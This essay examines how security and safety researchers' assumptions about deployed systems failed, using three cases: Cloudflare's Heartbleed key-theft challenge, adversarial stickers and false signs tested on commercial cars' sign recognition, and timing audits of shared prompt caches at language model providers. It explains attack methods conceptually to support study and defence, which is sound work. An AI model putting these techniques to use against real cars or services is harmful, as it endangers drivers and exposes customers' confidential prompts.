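# How often safety researchers' mental models of deployed systems turn out wrong

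## What it means for a threat model to be wrong, with the Heartbleed challenge as an example

A threat model is a statement of who might attack or misuse a system, what they can reach, and what harm would follow. Engineers who design secure software write one to establish what they are defending against. RFC 3552, a 2003 guide to internet security quoted in the mailing-list message *definitions?* (2019), focuses on the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. Eric Rescorla, in his textbook *SSL and TLS*, adds that designers should name the attacks they will not worry about, because otherwise they tend to get stuck trying to counter every possible threat. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now use threat models too. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, commissioned by the UK Government, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues list threat modelling among the practices for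 managing AI risk, as the policy institute IISD notes in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

A researcher who writes a threat model for a deployed system (a system in actual use, with its servers, software, data and settings) has to write about many things they have not seen. For example, a researcher judging what could go wrong with a company's online chatbot can send it messages and read the replies, but mostly can't see how the company has laid out its servers, what else runs on them, what its network lets through or what data went into the model. The company may have commercial and security reasons to keep these details private. The researcher fills the gaps with whatever is usual elsewhere, or with what the documentation seems to imply. The result is a mental model, a working picture of how the system fits together and behaves, including the parts that nobody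 has checked. Any error in this picture can carry over into the threat model.

The company's own engineers see more, but they guess too. They run software that strangers wrote, under settings that a colleague may have chosen years ago, and they often experiment on a copy of the system. To check a guess they need a direct test, meaning a measurement or experiment on the system itself, or on a close copy, that could show the assumption to be false. Such a test can be simple, but it is harder to arrange than it sounds.

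A well-documented example comes from outside AI, from April 2014. A company published its reasoning about a security flaw in full, invited the public to prove it wrong, and had its answer within the day, so nobody could tidy up the original belief in hindsight. (People write up the surprising cases, so one such case is poor evidence of how common these errors are.)

### What the bug exposed, and what Cloudflare expected

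OpenSSL is a software library that a large share of the world's web servers use to encrypt their connections. One of its minor features is the heartbeat, a short message that one computer sends and the other returns to show that the connection is still alive. The message includes its length, but some versions of OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. If an attacker sent a tiny message with a large stated length, the server would send back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory. Attackers could repeat this as often as they liked without leaving anything abnormal in the server's logs. The OpenSSL project disclosed the flaw, now known as Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014.

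Nobody seriously disputed that passwords and login cookies could leak this way. According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, a breach that affected an estimated 4.5 million patients of the American hospital operator Community Health Systems began with the bug. The open question was whether private keys could leak too. A website proves its identity with a secret number called a private key, and a public document called a certificate confirms that the key belongs to the site. A thief who has the key can impersonate the site and, in many set-ups, decrypt traffic recorded earlier. If keys could leak, practically every affected site would have to do more than patch its software. It would also have to make a new key, get a new certificate and have the old one revoked.

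Cloudflare, which relays traffic for other companies' websites and so held many customers' private keys, had private warning of Heartbleed and patched its servers on 31 March. Its engineers then spent much of their time trying to find out whether keys had been at risk. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014), published on 11 April, sets out their reasoning. A running program keeps much of its data in a region of memory called the heap, which tends to fill from low addresses upwards. NGINX, the web server software that Cloudflare used, loads the private key as soon as it starts, so the key gets a low address. Visitors' requests arrive later and get higher addresses. Heartbleed reads upwards from the request, so it should never reach the key.

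They also tested their reasoning. They altered a test copy of NGINX to print the address of every incoming heartbeat message, and none landed below the key, however many they sent. They then repeatedly attacked their own test server and searched gigabytes of the returned memory, finding configuration data and the occasional copy of the public certificate, but no private key. One block of memory did sit below the key, but they were satisfied that it held no incoming messages and lay much more than 64 kilobytes away. They concluded that stealing a key from most NGINX servers was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible".

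Cloudflare acknowledged that a server's private key might be briefly readable through Heartbleed just after a restart, and that no number of failed attempts could prove that stealing one was impossible. So its engineers set up a website outside the company's own network, deliberately left it vulnerable, and invited anyone to try to steal its key.

Someone did so about nine hours later, and Cloudflare added an update to the top of its original post saying "It turns out we were wrong." *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*, by Cloudflare's Nick Sullivan, names the first two solvers, who submitted their proofs within an hour of each other. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, had sent at least 2.5 million requests, and Ilkka Mattila of Finland's National Cyber Security Centre had needed only around a hundred thousand. Two more people succeeded by the next morning. A later Cloudflare post,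 *The Heartbleed Aftermath*, lists fourteen solvers and counts over 75 million attacks and 8,000 submissions in five days. Nine hours overstates the difficulty, because Indutny did not begin at once. His account, *Cracking Cloudflare's heartbleed challenge*, puts the time at three hours "and a certain amount of luck". Cloudflare came to think that a dedicated attacker would need no more than two hours.

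### Four questions to ask of a case

Treating the Heartbleed challenge only as a case of overconfidence misses most of its lessons. It is more useful to ask who assumed what, what someone tested, what the test found, and what changed as a result. These questions also apply to any other case in which someone tested an assumption.

It matters who held an assumption, because experts seldom agree on one, and those who do may have different reasons. Two days before Cloudflare's post, Errata Security's *Why heartbleed doesn't leak the private key [retracted]* (2014) had reached much the same conclusion by misreading the code. Its author believed that OpenSSL sent back a large, mostly unfilled buffer, which could contain only memory the program had already freed. The code actually copied live memory from beyond the end of the message. He wrote in his retraction that he could still picture the code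 he thought he had read, "but it's not the real code". Cloudflare's engineers had read the code correctly. Bruce Schneier, in *More on Heartbleed*, repeated Cloudflare's conclusion on 11 April without doing either analysis himself, recommending the reasoning as complicated but worth reading, and corrected it the next day. Others had thought the keys were at risk from the start, including the cryptographer Matthew Green, who reasoned in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2014) on 8 April that the key sat in the same memory that leaked, so an attacker could potentially get it.

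Most of what Cloudflare's engineers wrote was true. The key did load early, at a low address, and requests did land above it. Rubin Xu, a Cambridge doctoral student who was the third person to solve the challenge, describes his search in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Heartbleed and RSA private keys*. He looked in the leaked memory for several other secret values that the server computes from the key in advance and found none, as the argument about addresses would predict. But Cloudflare also assumed, without saying so in its post, that the key existed only where NGINX had put it. An RSA key is built on two large prime numbers, and anyone who learns one of them can work out the rest. Each time the server signed something with the key, OpenSSL calculated with these primes and left whole and partial copies of them across the heap, some of them where Heartbleed could read them. Thornton (2014), in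 *Re: heartbleed OpenSSL bug*, had already raised a similar objection in reply to the Errata Security argument, asking about the temporary buffers that a program needs only while it loads a key.

This also explains why Cloudflare's in-house test missed the problem. The more encrypted traffic a server handles, the more of these copies end up on the heap. The test server ran on a local machine with little such traffic, whereas the challenge site was busy, partly because people were attacking it. The test was direct and by most standards thorough, but its server differed from a real one in the one respect that affected the result. Whether a test server is realistic enough depends on which assumption is being tested, and the engineers had no reason to think that traffic mattered until they knew about the copies.

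Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm and one of the bug's two independent discoverers, reports on its website *The Heartbleed Bug* that its staff attacked some of the firm's own services from outside and took the secret keys. That test was better suited to the question, but it was hard to use because the account has no details of the servers or of how often the attack worked. Cloudflare also wrote on 11 April that there had been no verified reports of exposed keys. The public challenge settled the matter partly because anyone could attack the target and Cloudflare confirmed that the solvers had used only Heartbleed.

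Tests can also fail silently. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet for vulnerable servers in the weeks after the disclosure. Their program marked every server as safe until it found otherwise, so a server stayed marked as safe if the connection timed out. They later worked out that the program had wrongly marked between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts as safe. As with Cloudflare's fruitless search for keys, a test that had not really taken place looked the same as evidence of safety.

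Of the four questions, what changed is the hardest to answer, because people act for more than one reason. Cloudflare had already begun replacing its customers' certificates as a precaution when it launched the challenge, and the result made it hurry. It finished on 16 April, and its *Heartbleed Revisited* later put the total at over 100,000 certificates. Its initial hesitation was reasonable, because revoking that many certificates is expensive. Browsers download lists of revoked certificates, and Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reported that the list of its main certificate supplier, GlobalSign, had grown from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes. That produced around 40 gigabits per second of extra traffic, at an estimated cost of $400,000 a month. Believing that keys were safe would have spared everyone this expense, which was a good reason to test the belief properly.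 The lasting change was in the design of Cloudflare's systems. By 2019 it had moved the keys it managed out of the software that faces the internet, so that a single leak of that software's memory would no longer expose them.

The finding changed much less elsewhere. Durumeric and colleagues followed popular sites that were still vulnerable two days after the disclosure. About 73% of vulnerable hosts were patched within a month, but only 10% of the sites had replaced their certificates, and 14% of those had kept the old private key, which made the replacement useless. The researchers suspect that operators thought key theft was too uncertain to justify the work. By then the challenge had shown that stealing keys was practical, though not that any particular site's key had been stolen.

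### Three ways to be wrong

The Heartbleed challenge showed that the threat had been underestimated, since the system turned out to be less safe than assumed. People worry most about this kind of error, and it also makes the best story.

An overestimated threat is a case in which the test finds the system safer than the assumption implied, and Heartbleed probably supplies one of these as well. Codenomicon had suggested that 66% of encrypted websites were vulnerable. The figure was the combined market share of Apache and NGINX, the two main server programs that used OpenSSL. But some operators ran older versions without the bug, or had switched heartbeats off, or handled encryption on separate equipment. An outsider could see none of this directly, and many sites had patched within hours, before anyone could scan them. Durumeric and colleagues therefore had to bracket the answer:

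- For the ceiling, they found two days after the disclosure that 60% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular supported heartbeats. About 91% of those ran affected server software, and 0.60 × 0.91 comes to roughly 55%.
- For the floor, they used an earlier survey in which 32.6% of sites supported newer encryption protocols that had arrived in OpenSSL together with heartbeats. Of those, 72.7% ran affected server software, which gives 23.7%.

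So the true share was most likely between 24% and 55%. This was still a disaster, and the higher guess did little recorded harm in that first week. Overestimating a threat does generally do harm, though, because it diverts effort from other threats.

A threat model can also be wrong about cause, when people know how a system behaves but their accepted explanation fails a test. After the challenge showed that keys leaked, establishing why took about two more weeks. Sullivan at first suggested that a reboot of the challenge server might have left the key in memory that nothing had yet overwritten. Xu then traced the leak to an OpenSSL routine that freed memory without erasing it whenever a number outgrew its space. This explained the fragments he had exploited, of which he later counted 242 in 10,000 leaked blocks, but not the complete primes that other contestants had found. Matthew Arcus,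 who corresponded with him, pointed out that memory freed this way always has its first 16 bytes overwritten, so a whole prime could not survive there. The complete primes came from a second copy that OpenSSL made deliberately to speed up its arithmetic and kept for as long as the server ran. In *Searching for The Prime Suspect* (2014), John Graham-Cumming of Cloudflare mapped the memory in use and saw this second copy appear after the first request.

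Even when everyone agrees that the keys leak, the cause matters because people choose a remedy to fit it. If the reboot theory had been right, an operator who seldom restarted a server would have had little to fear. Under Xu's original account, erasing memory before freeing it would have been enough, and a patch to do that went to the OpenSSL team on 19 April. Graham-Cumming found that this alone would not have protected the primes from Heartbleed, and that the long-lived copies were particularly easy to extract.

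### Assumptions that were true once

A threat model can also be true when it is written and stop being true later. RFC 3552, the 2003 guide, assumed that the computers at either end of a connection had not been compromised and that the attacker controlled nearly everything in between. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a working draft (Arkko and Farrell, 2020), argues that this picture is "becoming outdated", in part because it served its purpose so well. Encryption now protects most traffic crossing the network, so attackers have turned to easier targets, such as people's devices and the large stores of data that online services hold. The draft considers the old model still valid but no longer sufficient by itself. Barnes, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, had revised an older model in a similar way, starting from an idealised eavesdropper and expanding its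 assumed powers to match attacks that had since come to light.

An ordinary software update can also make a correct threat model wrong. The Heartbleed bug was absent from the 1.0.0 versions of OpenSSL and first appeared in version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012. An administrator who believed in 2011 that heartbeats could not leak the server's memory was right, but became wrong on installing the new version. The administrator may well have upgraded for security, since experts were urging everyone to adopt the stronger encryption protocols that came with it. No test in 2011 would have caught the problem, so the administrator would have had to test again after the upgrade. Cloudflare, by contrast, could have discovered its mistake before publishing anything by testing under realistic traffic, because the stray copies were present on any busy server that ran the vulnerable code.

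## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

Many new cars have a camera and software that reads road signs, a function called traffic sign recognition. It may only show the driver the current speed limit, but in more automated cars it can also affect speed and braking. The software relies on a neural network, a program that learns to recognise signs from example pictures, and outsiders can rarely inspect the network in a given car. Academic researchers studying whether altered signs could trick cars therefore ran most of their experiments on networks that anyone can download, and inferred from the results what would happen on the road.

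Safety researchers had inferred that a few stickers could hide a stop sign from a car. Ningfei Wang, Alfred Chen and colleagues tested this on cars that people can buy (UC Irvine, 2025). Most of the altered signs had no effect, so researchers had overestimated the threat. But one design worked every time on a function where the original results suggested it would mostly fail. Researchers had also underestimated the threat of making a car see a sign that isn't there, which the team found reason to think is easier than hiding a real one.

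### What the academic studies had measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network misreads it, often in a way that a person would ignore or take for graffiti. An attacker can choose every pixel of a digital image, but a camera on the street sees an altered sign from changing distances and angles. The network also has to find the sign before it can read it. A network that finds and names objects in a whole scene is called an object detector.

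Some researchers initially doubted that altered signs would be a problem for object detectors. In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances. The detector found signs altered by one method only 45% as often as unaltered ones from half a metre away, but 96% as often from a metre and a half. They reasoned that a car driving towards such a sign would read most of its video frames correctly and so would usually make the right decision. In October *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that another group's altered signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. By December three of the same researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), had reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*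 that they could fool both.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it while approaching from 30 feet. Outdoors, the detector they had designed the stickers to fool missed the sign in 63.5% of frames. A second detector, which they had not used in the design, missed it in 47 of 249 frames (18.9%). The second figure is more relevant to cars, because an attacker who doesn't know which network a car runs has to hope that stickers designed for one network will also work on another.

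Later designs did better on this measure. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reported hiding signs from the detectors its attacks were designed for up to 92.4% of the time, and its outdoor results on other detectors average 46.1%. The attacks in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) averaged 89.8% across four detectors they were not designed for. The mean of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% is 51.6%, roughly what a reader of all three papers would have expected from an attack on an unfamiliar system.

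These percentages came from running detectors on recorded video, mostly without any of a car's own software. Zhao and colleagues filmed with mobile phones, including one fixed inside a moving car. They still concluded that their signs could be "a real threat to autonomous driving cars". This was a reasonable guess, because hiding had worked in at least 60% of frames at up to 30 km/h, and they noted that Apollo, an open driving platform, used a detector from the same family to find traffic lights.

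Eykholt and colleagues were more careful, and called the effect on a complete control system an open question. But they assumed that a real car would follow the majority of its detector's predictions, and their stickers had fooled their target detector in a majority of frames. Lu and colleagues had made much the same assumption about the car when they argued that there was no need to worry. The two groups disagreed about how many frames an attacker could affect, but neither checked how a car uses its detector's predictions.

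A few people had tested altered signs on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system, and describes this as the first such success. Jia and colleagues drove a new 2021 model past altered speed limit signs, and it failed to display the correct limit. They called the result potentially life-threatening, although they had tested a single unnamed model that could read only speed limits. They also noticed that the car displayed a limit only after it had passed the sign, a clue to how such systems work that they did not pursue.

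### Missing a frame and missing a sign

Counting frames can mislead because a car doesn't act on each frame separately. The detector passes its results to other software that tracks objects from frame to frame, plans the car's movements and operates the brakes. An attack succeeds at the component level if the detector gets the sign wrong, and at the system level if the car as a whole responds wrongly, for instance by driving over the stop line.

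In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues pointed out that published attacks for hiding objects from cars had been tested only at the component level. They printed full-size stop signs from the three designs described above, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often four detectors missed them at each distance. Their results mostly matched the original figures. Under the original conditions, Eykholt and colleagues' stickers worked in 61.0% of frames, compared with the 63.5% first reported.

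The team then used its measured detection rates in a simulated car, which had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and controllers like those in production driver-assistance software. The car approached stop signs at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, ten times at each speed. The attacks had succeeded against the detector about 45% of the time, averaged over five pairings of attack and detector, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign.

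The attacks had succeeded mostly at distances where the car did not yet need to detect the sign. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One of the signs from Zhao and colleagues cut the detection rate to 38% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but the rate was 90% at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had found the sign before the car needed to brake. The average success rate gave the distant frames as much weight as the closer ones, although missing the sign that far away made no difference.

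Tampering with stop signs could still cause violations. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work against the whole car, the rate of violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because nobody had designed them against a complete system. The simulation also used a tracker that the researchers had chosen, so it could not show what a carmaker's tracker would do.

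### Thirty combinations on four cars

For the study that appeared in 2025, Wang moved from simulation to commercial cars. The team tested the three academic designs on stop signs and speed limit signs, using four vehicle models. Some of the designs have two versions, each made for a different detector, and the team tested 30 combinations. Of these, 28 had no effect, giving a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

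The two percentages measure slightly different things. The original papers counted video frames in which an academic detector missed a sign, whereas the road tests recorded how a car read the sign while driving past. The frame counts were correct, but it was a mistake to treat them as a forecast for cars, because they were too high by a factor of almost eight.

The published success rates were also much too low in one case. A sticker design succeeded 100% of the time against one function of a commercial system, although the original paper had reported 18.9% on an unfamiliar detector. An engineer who ranked the three designs by their results on unfamiliar detectors would have put this one last, and might have left it out of a test on a limited budget. The 28 combinations that failed do not make an affected car any safer. Results from one detector in a car park were a poor guide to other detectors,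 and could be too high or too low.

People heard different halves of the result depending on where they read about it. UC Irvine's press release warned that cheap stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles and cause "unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations", but did not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations had failed. It also presented the demonstration as a first, although the two earlier reports of fooling a real car had appeared some years before. Someone who saw only the 6.67% average might conclude that the problem had gone away, but that average hides a complete success among many complete failures.

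### Why a car's memory matters

The researchers looked for the reason the attacks did so much worse than expected, and found what they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position, even if the camera no longer sees it. Carmakers do not document this behaviour, but it is common in current commercial systems. It makes sense because a lorry may briefly block the view, and the camera loses sight of a roadside sign shortly before the car reaches it. It would also fit the delay that Jia and colleagues had noticed in 2021, since a car that holds a speed limit in memory can wait to display it until the limit applies.

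Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack must work throughout the car's approach. A single correct detection is enough for the car to store the sign. Inventing a sign becomes easier, since the car also stores a false sign after one detection and keeps it without further interference from the attacker.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a car has ten separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that the chances are independent of one another. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each moment succeeds at all ten with a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 35%. Now suppose that a false sign fools the car with only 10% probability at each moment. The probability that it fails all ten times is again 0.9 to the tenth power, so it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. The attack that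 looked nine times better at each moment does about half as well overall. (This is an illustration and not the metric used in the study.)

The same assumptions also show how much depends on the rule by which the car decides that a sign is real:

| The car accepts a sign after | Hiding a real sign, 90% success at each moment | Inventing a sign, 10% success at each moment |
|---|---|---|
| six or more detections out of ten | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
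| two detections | 74% | 26% |
| one detection | 35% | 65% |

The top row is close to the majority rule that both the worried researchers and the sceptics had in mind in 2017 and 2018. The bottom row represents a car that stores every detection. A carmaker might well choose something in between, because a car that acted on every detection would react to many harmless mistakes. An outsider cannot tell which rule a car uses by studying its detector.

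The weakest assumption is that the results at the ten moments are independent. Stickers that fool a camera at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too, and if the result were the same at all ten moments, the attacks would succeed 90% and 10% of the time, with or without memory. Real cars should fall somewhere between full independence and identical results. But attacks vary a good deal with distance, as the simulation showed, so an attacker can't count on the same result all the way to the sign.

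The 2025 study replaced this kind of rough calculation with new success metrics that model memory mathematically, and used them to rescore earlier attacks. Some of the hiding attacks scored 6.6% or less. The similarity to the 6.67% from the road tests is a coincidence, since that figure is two successes in thirty. Several of the study's seven observations contradict claims in earlier papers.

The earlier claims are understandable. Jia and colleagues had argued that hiding a sign is easier than inventing one, because hiding only requires removing the features a detector looks for, while inventing requires a convincing imitation of them. Their measurements supported this: on the four unfamiliar detectors, hiding worked in 71% to 98% of frames and inventing in only 12% to 55%. They were right about the detectors alone, but inventing a sign can become easier than hiding one when the car remembers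 signs. Zhao and colleagues also reported the attack's best run of 100 consecutive frames in each video, a little over three seconds, to see whether enough successes built up to cause a wrong decision. That statistic is helpful if the car relies on the majority of recent frames. If the car remembers signs, the worst frame matters more to an attacker trying to hide one, because a single detection may be enough for the car to remember it.

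In 2017, sceptics said that altered stop signs would not mislead a moving car. For hiding attacks on the cars tested in 2025, they were mostly right, though partly by luck. They had relied on the car reading the sign correctly in most frames, but later designs defeated detectors in most frames. They had also observed that an alteration works only over a limited range of distances. This mattered more than they realised, because a car with memory needs to read the sign at only one distance.

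### Whether memory is the whole explanation

The study calls memory "one potential major factor", and the caution is appropriate because an attack can also fail when stickers designed for one network do not work on the network in the car. From outside, a car that never misread the sign looks the same as a car that misread it nine times out of ten but remembered the one correct reading. If memory caused most of the failures, better stickers would face the same obstacle, but if the stickers merely suited the wrong network, an attacker could try others.

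False signs help separate the two explanations. Memory can only make a false sign more likely to succeed, so it can't be the reason one fails. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several designs of false stop sign on eight academic detectors. The design by Zhao and colleagues succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for, but mostly less than 5% of the time on the others. Such a sign would be unlikely to fool a car whose detector is unknown, however good the car's memory.

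Ma and colleagues also tested false signs on the road, and their results fit the prediction that inventing a sign is easier. They drove two commercial cars past a new design, which looks to people like ordinary street art or advertising, ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that was not there in 97% of runs overall. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. Otherwise, the car might have displayed the false sign from memory on later runs, and the team could have counted one success ten times.

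The 97% result alone does not prove the point about memory. The design was new, so the improvement over earlier false signs may come more from the design than from the cars, and the test included no car without memory for comparison. Wang and Chen also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent replication. The team recorded what the dashboard or central screen displayed, and a wrong speed limit there may make some cars brake and have no effect on others.

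Ma and colleagues returned to simulation to test the effect on driving. The older false stop signs made the car stop in none of ten runs, and the new one made it stop in all ten. The detector did register the older designs, but too late. In a separate outdoor comparison, the design by Zhao and colleagues worked only from about 15 metres, while the new one worked from as far as 30. So one detection may be enough to put a false sign into a car's memory, but it has to come early enough for the car to act on it. Distance also mattered in the 2023 simulation, where the hiding attacks had worked at the wrong distances.

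### How far the road tests reach

The tests covered four car models and two types of sign, a small part of the car market and of what a car has to read. If the 30 combinations were a random sample of all possible ones, two successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 22%. Even 22% is well below 51.6%, so it seems safe to conclude that the forecast from the original papers was too high for these attacks. But the real uncertainty is larger, because the combinations were not a random sample and reused the same few cars and designs. Researchers had also published those designs years earlier for other targets, and an attacker who could practise on a particular car would presumably do better.

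The study also left the brands unnamed. Ma and colleagues did the same, citing responsible disclosure, the practice of giving manufacturers time to fix a weakness before others learn how to exploit it. This is a good reason, but without brand names, drivers cannot find out whether their own car has the function that failed every time, and other researchers cannot easily repeat the test on the same model.

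The tested cars also all came from one period. Newer driving systems may use models that interpret text and pictures together. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes an attack on such models with written signs, but does not consider it a danger to existing vehicles yet. A software update could also change cars already on the road by replacing the detector or altering how many detections a car needs before it accepts a sign, much as an OpenSSL update introduced Heartbleed on servers that had been safe. In the illustration above, requiring two detections instead of one would double an attacker's chance of hiding a sign and more than halve the chance of making the car accept a nonexistent one, without any change to the detector that academic studies examine.

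## Whether customers of a language model service are isolated from one another

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to language models over the internet, and many customers send prompts to the same computers. These providers store work done on earlier prompts so that they don't have to repeat it. Customers generally assumed that a stranger's prompts could not affect anything they could observe. Researchers tested 17 providers in 2024 and found that seven shared stored work among all their customers. Someone who suspected that another customer was using a particular text could therefore check.

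### What providers store and what it can reveal

A language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first computes a set of numbers for every token in the prompt, then uses those numbers to generate its answer. Many prompts begin the same way. A shop's chatbot, for example, sends the model the same long instructions before every shopper's question, and each new message in a conversation is sent with all the earlier ones. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the numbers for the start of a prompt for minutes or hours. If a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens, the provider reuses the stored numbers and processes only the rest of the prompt.

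When DeepSeek (2024) introduced caching that August, it gave the example of a very long prompt (about 128,000 tokens), where caching cut the wait for the first word of the answer from 13 seconds to half a second. DeepSeek also cut the price of reused tokens by up to 90%, and OpenAI now offers discounts of up to 95%.

The model still writes each answer afresh, so caching changes only how soon the answer arrives. But if two customers share a cache, one can send a text, notice that the answer starts unusually early, and conclude that somebody else has recently sent a text with the same beginning. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning that information escapes through a by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes.

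The leak is narrow because the curious customer must already have a candidate text that matches the other customer's exactly from the first token, and OpenAI's current models don't cache anything shorter than 1,024 tokens. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a competitor could still find out that a company is using a particular set of confidential instructions, or a journalist could check whether a supposedly leaked set is genuine. Neither would learn which customer had sent the text. An ordinary private conversation is much harder to check for, because few people could guess it word for word.

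### Who had promised isolation

Some providers had said that caches were separate. DeepSeek described each user's cache as "isolated and logically invisible to others" in its announcement, and Anthropic and OpenAI had documented that different organisations did not share caches for their chat models. In many other cases, customers have had to rely on general privacy assurances. Kimi, for example, currently promises in its *Data Processing and Security* that different users' data is "strictly isolated and cannot be viewed by others".

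A promise like this doesn't settle whether customers are isolated, because it can be true even when they share a cache. Customers can't view each other's data through the cache and can only time their own requests. An engineer who judges privacy by what appears in the answers could therefore share a cache between customers without seeing a conflict. Fireworks AI still reasons partly this way in *Prompt caching* about dedicated deployments, in which a customer rents computers for itself and may serve many users of its own. All requests to such a deployment share one cache by default. Fireworks considers privacy preserved because caching doesn't change the outputs, but it also acknowledges "a minor risk" of a timing attack.

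### Comparing two sets of response times

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested the 17 providers in September and October 2024. They had no access to the providers' computers, so they sent prompts and measured how long the answers took.

A single fast answer proves little, since response times vary with the network and with how busy the provider is. The researchers therefore compared two sets of times. One set came from new prompts, which the provider had to process in full. The other came from prompts whose beginning had just arrived in an earlier request, so the provider might have cached it. If it had no cache, or kept separate caches for the two senders, the sets should differ only by chance. (Comparing two sets of answers in a similar way can expose a provider that serves an altered model.)

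They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one they saw would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. This is far stricter than the 5% threshold common in many sciences. At 5%, testing 17 providers that cached nothing would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false alarm. At one in 100 million, that chance is about one in six million. With a false alarm, they would also have publicly accused a named company of a privacy flaw it did not have.

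The audit distinguished three levels of sharing by changing who sent the earlier prompt:

- If the same user sends both prompts, a difference shows that the provider caches prompts at all.
- If a colleague in the same organisation sends the first prompt, a difference shows that the organisation's members share a cache.
- If someone from an unrelated organisation sends it, a difference shows that all customers share one.

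Testing in this order makes a negative result at the third level easier to interpret. If the test has already detected caching for a single user, it works on that provider, so finding no shared caching between organisations is decent evidence that they are isolated.

### Seven providers that shared with everyone

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them, including OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and Fireworks, shared a cache among all customers. People had underestimated the threat at these seven, in most cases without ever stating their assumption that customers were isolated from one another. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them.

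The chat services of Anthropic and OpenAI behaved as documented: they shared a cache within an organisation, and the audit detected no sharing between organisations. This result is as informative as the others, because the test could have contradicted the documentation. OpenAI is also among the seven because the audit covered one of its embedding models, which did share a cache globally. (An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, mostly for use in search.) Someone who had read about OpenAI's chat models, or even tested them, would have been wrong to assume that the company's other models worked the same way.

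The audit also produced unplanned evidence that OpenAI's embedding model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not made public. In a decoder-only model, the numbers computed for a token don't depend on later tokens, so a provider can reuse the numbers for the beginning of a text whatever follows. In some other language models, the numbers depend on the whole text, so changing the end changes the numbers for the beginning and leaves nothing to reuse. Gu and colleagues saw faster responses when two texts shared a beginning but had different endings, as expected if the model was decoder-only. Someone writing a threat model for prompt caching would naturally have focused on what customers could learn about each other, and would probably have missed what they could learn about the provider.

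### The caching that the test missed

DeepSeek had announced in August 2024 that it cached prompts automatically for all customers, and it reported the number of reused tokens with each response. Yet the audit's timing test, run a month or two later, failed to detect this caching. Because the test could not detect even a customer's own cache, the audit could neither confirm nor refute DeepSeek's promise of isolation between customers.

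Several features of DeepSeek's system could have hidden the effect. It kept the cache on disks, which take time to read, and it did not guarantee that every repeated prompt would be served from the cache. DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, which describes the present system, adds that building a cache entry takes seconds, so a prompt repeated too soon may not be in the cache yet. The half-second response in the announcement was also for an exceptionally long prompt. If the saving shrinks in proportion to length, caching would save at most 0.4 seconds on a prompt of 4,000 tokens.

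*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), a later audit, shows how often timing alone can fail to detect caching. It tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, using the same threshold and also recording the token counts that some providers report. The counts revealed caching in nine of the 18 set-ups, and the timing test detected only two of those nine. In one of the two, Groq's cached prompts took longer on average (0.77 seconds) than its uncached ones (0.46 seconds), so the test had detected a difference but not the speed-up it was meant to find. Timing was still useful, because it provided the only evidence of caching in three Fireworks set-ups.

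The strict threshold explains part of this. Fahey used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on D, the largest difference between the shares of the two sets that arrived within any given response time. With 250 times in each set, the probability of a difference that large by chance is roughly 2e^(−250D²). D must reach about 0.28 for that probability to fall below one in 100 million, whereas 0.12 would be enough at the 5% threshold.

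Suppose that only a fraction f of repeated prompts are served from the cache. The rest behave exactly like new prompts, so D cannot exceed f, however fast the cached ones are. The test will therefore miss a cache that works for fewer than about 28% of repeats. In one of Fahey's set-ups, where two accounts reached OpenAI through an intermediary, the token counts showed reuse in 4.8% of requests. Detecting that from timing would have taken more than 8,000 pairs of requests, even if every reuse had been unmistakable.

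Loosening the threshold would not have solved the problem. In two tests between separate accounts at Groq, the probabilities of a chance result were 0.8% and 0.2%. A 5% threshold would have flagged both, but the token counts showed no sharing in the first test and complete sharing in the second.

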